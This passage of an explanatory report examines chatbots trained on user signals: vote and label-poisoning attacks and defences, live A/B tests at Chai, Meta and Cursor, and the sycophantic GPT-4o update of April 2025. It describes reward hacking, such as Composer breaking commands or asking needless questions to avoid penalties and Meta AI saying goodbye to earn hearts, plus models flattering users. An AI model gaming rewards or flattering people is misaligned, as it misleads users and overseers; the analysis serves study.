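Without any defences, the attacker pays little more than the cost of the classifier, about $440. Several measures can raise this:

- **Limits per user.** If each account could submit 100 prompts, the attack on first place would need 2,060 accounts.
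- **Logins.** Linking each account to a phone number or an existing social media profile makes it more expensive to create, though it may also change who takes part.
- **CAPTCHAs.** A test that is hard for bots adds a small cost to every vote.
- **Unique prompts.** If the site ignores votes on repeated prompts, the attacker has to train a classifier for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each. The 3,127 votes would then cost about $6,900.

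The researchers also designed an anomaly test that calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast the same votes as the user being tested. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users vote that unusually. The test caught attackers who voted randomly when their target was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those comparisons could avoid detection.

The site could catch these attackers by publishing slightly altered rankings and looking for people whose votes followed them. Larger alterations worked better but made the leaderboard less accurate. An attacker with enough money could get past any of these defences by paying many real people to vote.

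Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins and more CAPTCHAs. As of January 2025, its operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

A company that collects thumbs ratings could use most of the same defences. Attackers would find it harder to imitate ordinary users, because the company doesn't publish how those users rate each answer. But attackers would also need far fewer prompts, because every answer would come from the model they wanted to change.

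### Limiting the damage without finding the attacker

Some defences limit how much bad ratings can change a model, whoever gives them. One uses a property of DPO in simple models that score responses by adding up weighted features. In these models, flipping the label on a pair of responses changes the gradient, which determines the next training update, by an amount that depends on how much the responses' features differ but not on how far training has progressed.

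Yang, Xu and Lai used this property in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) to choose small sets of labels that, if flipped, would together push a model towards an attacker's goal. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the same researchers used it to defend against such attacks. The company calculates how much damage flipping each pair's label could do, then removes the *K* pairs that could do the most, where *K* is the largest number of flips it expects.

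If the dataset has *N* pairs and the most damaging remaining pair could change its own gradient by δ, then *K* flips can change the average gradient by at most

*K* × δ / (*N* − *K*)

With 10,000 pairs and 100 flips, this is about 1% of δ. However, the company has to guess *K*, and it removes the pairs whose responses differ most, which may be among the most informative. A gentler version gives these pairs less weight instead of removing them.

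Yang and colleagues tested the defence on three preference datasets, but their guarantees apply only to simple models, and their tests on more complex ones are preliminary. The method protects against flipped labels on existing pairs, whereas an ordinary user adds new examples.

A company can also screen what a model is about to learn. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) does this by having another language model judge claims first. This could block claims that the judge can identify as false, but it would probably work less well for recent news, where true claims are also unfamiliar to the judge. The paper also cites CAPTURE, a 2026 method that distinguishes real changes in a user's preferences from poisoning in an AI agent's memory but doesn't cover changes to the model itself.

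Attackers can also adapt, because each update lets them see whether their ratings worked and choose the next ones accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed a way to calculate an upper limit on the average harm such an attacker could cause over time. The limit holds for any strategy, as long as the attacker controls no more than a given share of the data and each example stays within set bounds.

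In the simplest case, an average of ratings that are each 0 or 1, bad-faith ratings that make up 2% of the total can move the expected average by at most 2 percentage points. The calculation is harder for systems that learn from one example at a time, because each bad example changes the starting point for the next update. Bose and colleagues use the result to choose settings such as the learning rate, accepting some loss of accuracy on clean data to reduce the worst-case effect of bad examples.

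The researchers tested this on image classifiers and on a simple reward model that predicted how helpful or correct an answer was. With 1% to 5% of the image data poisoned, the attacks they tried did less harm than the calculated limit. But all these models were linear, and the researchers left deep learning, which includes all large language models, to future work.

Such a guarantee also depends on how the company measures harm. In the image experiments, the researchers measured it across ordinary data, so a low limit could still allow serious errors on a rare topic. To protect rare topics, a company would need to measure worst-case harm on each one separately, including those with hardly any honest ratings.

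## Live tests of models trained on user signals

Unlike a correlation in conversation logs, an A/B test can show that a new version of a chatbot changed how users behave. But it covers only the behaviour that the company measures while the test runs. The results below all come from the chatbots' developers, who choose which tests to report, though several developers describe their failures in detail.

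### Chai: longer conversations or more return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* reports some of the earliest tests of this kind. Chai's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its developers trained small reward models on users' behaviour and used them to choose the highest-scoring of four drafts of each reply, a method called best-of-N sampling. They did not use the reward models to retrain the chatbot itself, a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J.

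Chai tested its chatbot with three different reward models, each on a separate group of new users for 30 days, and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing "retry", and the third whether both would happen.

| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
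|---|---|---|
| Continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a company that measured only length would have chosen the version of the three that kept the fewest users. In this test, the gain of more than 30% in retention came from a version whose conversations were only 17% longer, although the paper's summary says that an increase of up to 70% in length "translates to" that gain.

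*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar conflict in the logs of Zo, an older social chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest sessions came back less often than average, and those who came back most often had shorter sessions. This is only a correlation, and the two groups may have wanted different things.

Conversation length and retention don't measure whether the conversations were good for people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that two kinds of messages predicted longer conversations: those in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience and those that ascribed grand significance to something. If such messages keep people talking, they would register as an improvement in a test like Chai's.

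### BlenderBot 3x: ratings checked by outsiders

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States in August 2022. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022) described a plan to keep improving the chatbot by training it on its conversations in large batches rather than continuously. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x.

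The team analysed about 228,000 conversations from about the first three months. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.3% of the chatbot's messages, more than 20 times the rate of hearts on Meta AI. About 30% of users were abusive or tried to provoke the chatbot, and the team filtered their ratings with the troll detection that Ju and colleagues had developed.

Crowdworkers then judged some of the same messages, which gives a rare check on what ordinary ratings mean:

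| Users' rating | Messages that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 90% |
| None | 83% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 46% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38% |

A thumbs-up added little information, because most unrated messages were good too. A thumbs-down was more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of about half the messages that users had called nonsensical or inappropriate. The crowdworkers may have misjudged some of these messages because they weren't part of the conversation.

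A reward model trained on 94,000 user ratings agreed with crowdworkers' verdicts 81% of the time. One trained on 23,000 crowdworker ratings agreed 89% of the time, and adding the user ratings barely improved this. The test was biased towards the crowdworkers' data, because other crowdworkers supplied the verdicts. But the result still suggests that the improvement in BlenderBot 3x depended a lot on paid annotation. In early trials with a smaller model, training directly on users' ratings brought no significant gain. The chatbot improved when it was trained on labels that the reward model had given to every message.

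After three rounds of this, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the chatbot's responses good, up from 85.3%. In the public deployment, thumbs-ups rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages and thumbs-downs fell from 1.63% to 1.40%, but these figures come from only 957 conversations. If those conversations were as long as the earlier ones and were split equally between the two versions, thumbs-downs fell from about 95 to 81, which could easily be chance, and thumbs-ups rose from about 123 to 201, which is less likely to be.

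Learning from feedback didn't make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the smaller model gave safe responses 64% of the time before training and 60% after. Xu and colleagues raised this to over 99% by adding examples of polite deflections in unsafe conversations and negative examples to discourage deflecting in harmless ones.

### Love Reactions on Meta AI

Han and colleagues at Meta later tested a much sparser signal on a much larger product, the Meta AI assistant. The signal was the Love Reaction, a heart that users can leave on a message by pressing and holding it.

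To choose a signal, Han and colleagues looked at which first-day reactions predicted that a new user would be active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much each person had used the assistant on the first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

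This link is weaker than it sounds. If the ratio is the share of messages that receive a heart, 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of 0.1%. Enthusiastic people may also be more likely to leave hearts and to return, without one causing the other.

The reward model was a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, trained on a million messages to predict which ones had received a heart. Hearts were rare, so the researchers raised the share of hearted messages in the training data to 10%. Given one hearted and one unhearted message at random, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. But the two messages usually came from different conversations, and hearts are more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI. The model could therefore do well partly by identifying the kind of conversation. It was poor at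 telling factual answers from false ones.

Han and colleagues then had it score ten Meta models' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen when it tested those models live. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, and even 0.80 would be strong. But none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is optimised for it.

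In the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
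|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The reward model had correctly predicted both gains but overestimated their size. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, while the actual gains were 9.7% and 28%.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger. These intervals treat every answer as independent, but Meta randomised users rather than answers, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The real uncertainty is therefore probably greater, and the smaller gain could be due to chance, though the larger almost certainly isn't.

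Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, score gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 52% and 56% of the time. The loss was small at the lower weight and noticeable at the higher one. Unsafe answers rose by about the same amount in both versions, so the paper's statement that training maintained helpfulness and safety is generous.

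### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In most of these cases, the user had presumably already decided to leave, and the farewell was a polite response. The reward model learned only the correlation between farewells and hearts, so training made farewells more common even when nobody was leaving.

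In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the most heavily optimised version repeatedly said goodbye. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The farewells were the most obvious symptom, but they explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. Raising unnecessary farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase hearts by only about 2%, even if they earned hearts at double the average rate, as genuine farewells did. Most of the increase probably came from the tone. The optimised versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

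Shorter conversations could also have raised the rate of hearts per answer. If a user leaves one heart at the end of every chat, and chats shrink from ten answers to eight, the rate rises by 25% even though the user is no happier. The published results don't include conversation length or the number of returning users, so they can't rule this out.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by giving heart reactions a low weight. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, which should allow the model to say goodbye to a user who is leaving but not to one who has just arrived.

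### Meta's AI characters: when a high score was a warning

A second Meta team used the same kinds of signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions over nine months, each for seven days against the version then in use.

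The tests measured "breadth", based on how many days people used the characters, and "depth", the amount of use among people who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These gains can't be attributed to user signals alone, because the main reward came from paid annotators who judged which response was more engaging, and some versions added features. For example, letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%.

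The twelfth version, V12, was the exception. A reward model based on user traffic rated its responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Yet breadth hardly changed in the live test, and depth fell by 2.9%. Another reward model, based on internal testers' conversations, had rated V12's responses higher only 43.7% of the time. V12 also used far more emojis than most other versions.

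This complicates the 0.95 correlation that Han and colleagues found. A reward model can rank ordinary models well but fail on one that training has pushed too far towards the features it scores highly. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did better, but the threshold is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one clear failure.

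They also decided that models of user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and listed four biases:

- **Endings.** Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
- **Delay.** Users tend to rate the final answer and not the clarifying question that made it possible, so the reward model prefers long answers to questions.
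- **Topic.** The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so the model can predict a rating from the topic alone.
- **Earlier mood.** The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest response.

The team used predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations to help select examples for the model to imitate, whereas Han and colleagues used predicted hearts as a direct reward with a low weight. The products are too different to tell from their results which approach is better.

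Nie and colleagues also found that correcting the reward model isn't always enough. They removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations. If so, one version's habits can pass to the next through logged conversations, even when no user rewards them.

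### Gradual changes and week-long tests

Meta compared each new set of characters only with the previous version, so a change could build up across versions without being visible in any single test. Between the first version and the fifteenth, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, since the chatbot also became less preachy. But a chatbot that was becoming more sycophantic could show the same trend. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the positive responses were justified.

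The depth measure leaves out people who didn't use the characters during the test, so it can fall even when use rises. Suppose that in the old version's group, 50 of 100 people send 20 messages each. In the new version's group, 50 people send 21 each, and another 10 try it and send 2 each. Total use has increased, but the average among active users has fallen from 20 messages to about 18. The two sets of active users are no longer random samples of the same population. This is unlikely to explain V12's result, since breadth hardly changed, but it could distort other comparisons.

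A week is also too short to show whether someone becomes dependent on a chatbot or later regrets its advice. Longer tests would help measure retention, as Chai's did, but they can still miss harms that the company doesn't measure. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 also did well in its A/B tests.

### Cursor: rewards for doing nothing

Code editors should offer a better signal, because programmers can often tell whether code works. Before Cursor trained Composer on user interactions, it used the same approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

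0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit to users was fewer interruptions, which was the aim, but the acceptance rate alone makes the model look much more productive than it was.

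According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code. Separately, an early version learned during reinforcement learning to lengthen its completions with comments, and the team had to penalise unnecessary comments.

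A reward of zero for silence makes sense for Tab because the programmer can keep typing. Composer, however, carries out tasks that users have asked for, and similar chances to avoid a penalty led to the two exploits described earlier.

An example with invented numbers helps explain the broken commands. Suppose success has a reward of 1 and failure has a reward of −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the company discards every attempt that contains a broken command, breaking the command has a reward of 0, so training favours it on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. If a broken command also has a reward of −1, breaking it never has a higher expected reward than trying the task.

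Clarifying questions were harder to deal with because they are sometimes the right response. Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, no matter how rarely the model edited. They don't give the formula that fixed this.

Composer's 2% to 3% gains in its live test may have come partly from speed, since the new version was also 10.3% faster. When Chai's developers delayed their chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Programmers may respond to delays differently, but the Composer test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better work and how much from faster work.

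### Do real users make exploits easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users help expose exploits of the reward. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is the point in doubt.

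Their own examples only partly support the argument. Cursor's engineers noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring, not because users complained. The broken commands may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance couldn't affect training while the company was discarding those examples. Monitoring also works in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions, in which the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. The engineers noticed and added rewards to correct such behaviour.

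User reactions are most useful for training when users can see a failure soon after it happens and the company records their reaction as negative. This works for code that crashes at once, but not for a bug that surfaces a month later or a security flaw in code that users keep because it works. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, so the training signal mostly reflects what they notice in that time.

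Meta AI's farewells show that a reward based on user reactions can miss a problem even when users see it. Anyone who said hello and got a goodbye could tell that something was wrong. But the reward was based on hearts, so a reply that annoyed a user counted the same as the 99.9% of messages that got no reaction.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users checking in only every few hours. They think user feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. That should make it harder for agents to earn good ratings by avoiding the work. But users will see less of how the agent did the work, so shortcuts that leave the result looking right could become harder to catch.

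## Case report: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. So many users complained about its flattery that the company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout ended. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out in the last days of April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fuller one is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in which OpenAI gave this timeline:

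| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout ends |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use and feedback, and decides that the model isn't behaving as expected |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | A full return to an earlier version begins and takes about 24 hours |
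| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the fuller account |

The updated model did more than flatter people. OpenAI wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Users posted many examples. When one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived, ChatGPT replied that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report from February 2026. When someone proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift, ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and praised the user's planning of production, safety and marketing, in a reply quoted by Willison (2025) in *30th April 2025*. According to the title of the user's Reddit post, ChatGPT also recommended investing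 $30,000.

Some of these users were trying to provoke absurd answers, and people shared the worst ones. The examples show how extreme the model's answers could be, but not how often it gave such answers in ordinary conversations. OpenAI gave no figures for this in either account.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

In its April account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to its May account, the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

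OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company didn't say what that signal measured. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Those cases fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a short user profile can make models more agreeable.

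OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and others have simplified it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, says the thumbs reward alone weakened the other rewards, but OpenAI attributed the weakening to all the changes combined.

The distinction matters because OpenAI tests many small training changes separately before combining them. An example with invented numbers shows how each change could look harmless. Suppose the existing rewards favour correcting a user's false belief over agreeing with it by 0.5, and each of three changes moves this gap by 0.2 towards agreement. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, training at β = 5 gives these results:

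| Changes included | Reward gap in favour of agreeing | Agreement rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 3% |
| Any one | −0.3 | 9% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 21% |
| All three | +0.1 | 41% |

Each change alone adds about 5 percentage points. If the three effects simply added up, the agreement rate would be about 19%, less than half the actual figure.

To measure the effect of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models. It has published neither such a test nor the weights of its rewards, whereas Meta reported live results for three different weights on predicted heart reactions.

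Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, give a more definite diagnosis. After examining the update's components, OpenAI's teams reportedly found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article doesn't describe the tests behind this conclusion, so it can't replace a published comparison.

### Problems that predated the update

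The rollback restored a version from late March, which OpenAI called GG internally. GG was also sycophantic, though OpenAI described its responses as more balanced, which suggests that something in the April update had made the model worse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

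User preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before April. People involved in training it told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that an internal shift towards user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and considerably increased the number of daily users.

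The blogger ziyunli quotes further details from that report in a post with the same title. Employees called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on these signals because GPT-4o was so successful with users.

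If these accounts are right, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on a good deal of user approval before it added the thumbs reward. That adds to the case against user signals in general, but it also makes it harder to argue that the new reward was decisive, because GPT-4o had become sycophantic without it.

The system prompt is another possible cause. OpenAI wrote that it changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce much of the harm quickly. Willison suspected that the change included removing an instruction to "match the user's vibe", though OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. If he was right, some of the flattery came from instructions rather than training. But a new instruction can also suppress a habit that came from training, so we can't tell the cause from the fix.

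The April update is the best-documented public failure of this kind, but it is a single case in which several things changed at once. It became public because the flattery was so blatant. GG was sycophantic enough for Altman to complain about it, yet OpenAI put it back into service. We can therefore infer little from the April case about how often milder failures happen.

### Why the review missed it

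Before a release, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation, along with safety tests that mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. This gap was surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, discouraged sycophancy, and employees had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the launch process.

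The A/B test helped select among candidate models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. This process resembles best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of responses and users in place of the reward model. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, and people liked flattery, the test would have favoured the most flattering one.

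User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to launch, so the A/B test wasn't an independent check on the thumbs reward.

The expert testers were better placed to notice a problem, and some did, but accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers felt the model was slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In either case, the company knew that testers had doubts and launched anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

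Users liked HH in the A/B test but complained about it within days of release. One explanation is that people in an A/B test mostly see their own conversations, and a compliment is more convincing when you don't know that everyone else is getting one. After the release, users could compare replies and test the model with trick prompts, much as the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues did.

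The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority. OpenAI didn't publish the model's ratings after release, so we don't know whether the average user disliked it. If most users still gave it a thumbs-up, a few detailed complaints were a better guide than the ratings. Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users expose exploits would then hold, but only because OpenAI looked at more than the reward.

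### The promised changes

OpenAI announced these changes across its two accounts:

- **Launch decisions.** Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (making things up) could block a launch, even if the A/B results were good.
- **Testing.** Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process. Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would have an "alpha" phase for users who volunteered to give feedback.
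- **Training.** The company would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and revise its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy.
- **User control.** People would be able to choose between several default personalities.
- **Communication.** OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment on launch decisions addresses the failure most directly, because it lets testers' judgement override user approval. Alpha-phase volunteers could help if they describe problems in detail, but they may be unusually enthusiastic users.

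Optimizing for long-term satisfaction may not fix the problem, depending on how the company measures it. HH did well on both preferences and daily return visits, so giving more weight to returning users might have favoured it even more. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had helped them might be a better measure.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. It also said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't explain what had changed in training.

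### Attachment to GPT-4o

That same month, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts found GPT-5 safer, though a psychiatrist who helped test it said it couldn't detect harmful patterns over long conversations. Many users found it cold, and the backlash was so strong that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

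The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from its popularity.

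OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that feedback from people who liked its warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1% figure understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for each new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

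More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including some against GPT-4o's retirement. One user, Brandon Estrella, said that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate it. Their approval was deliberate and lasting, so a company that measured satisfaction over months would still have counted them as satisfied. Some may have been right that the model was good for them, and others may have become dependent on it.

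The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT during the same period, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of what happened over the spring and summer. The Human Line Project, a support group, says GPT-4o was involved in most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot, so it would probably appear in many cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

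An A/B test could easily miss harm to the users at greatest risk, because they may be too few to affect the average. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The gameable users in Williams and colleagues' simulations were also a small minority.

### What the lawsuits allege

In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT users. Several later complaints describe sycophancy as a deliberate design choice. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic to keep users engaged.

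Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's April 2025 account as an admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the update it had just withdrawn, so the quotation is weaker evidence about other versions of the model.

Florida's attorney general makes a similar argument in a *Complaint* (2026), alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT reluctant to say no so that people would talk longer, supply more training data and buy subscriptions. The evidence it cites is about ChatGPT's behaviour. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". A former OpenAI researcher found that ChatGPT agreed with one man in 86% of its messages during a long delusional episode and flattered him in 91%. These figures support the claim that ChatGPT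 was sycophantic, but they don't show which training signals made it so or that anyone intended it. Many of the "yes" answers may have been correct.

OpenAI's public statements and its employees' accounts establish that the company trained on user approval, tracked return visits and launched HH despite testers' doubts. These decisions could have produced a flattering model without anyone intending to build one. The employees' warnings about user signals make it harder to call the outcome unforeseeable, but they don't show that OpenAI intended it.

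The courts have not yet settled the question. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued in October 2026, citing sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. With Florida's case, similar claims are now before nine state courts.

OpenAI's own records may provide better evidence. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the subpoena demands documents on sycophancy and user retention. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). If its engineers ever trained the April update without the thumbs reward, those documents could show how much difference the reward made.

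## Detecting and correcting the distortion

A company can detect or correct the distortion when it collects feedback, when it turns the feedback into a reward, and when it decides whether to release the new model. Researchers have tested few methods for doing this on a deployed chatbot that learns from real users' ratings. Most are supported only by small experiments and by an understanding of how the feedback loop goes wrong.

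### Collecting better feedback

When the users who write the prompts also rate the answers, one check is to have other people judge a random sample of both. These raters need time and access to sources, since persuasive wrong answers fooled even the paid raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If users approve of certain answers far more often than outsiders do, the company can examine those answers for distortion. But outsiders can be wrong too. They don't know, for example, whether a user's boss is unfair, and the company has to remove personal details that might matter to the answer.

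Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators, then checking and rebalancing the data according to whether users' claims are valid. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, accurate raters chose the agreeing answer 70 times because the user was right in 70 pairs. If the company counts each of the other 30 pairs 2.33 times, the agreeing answer wins half of the weighted comparisons.

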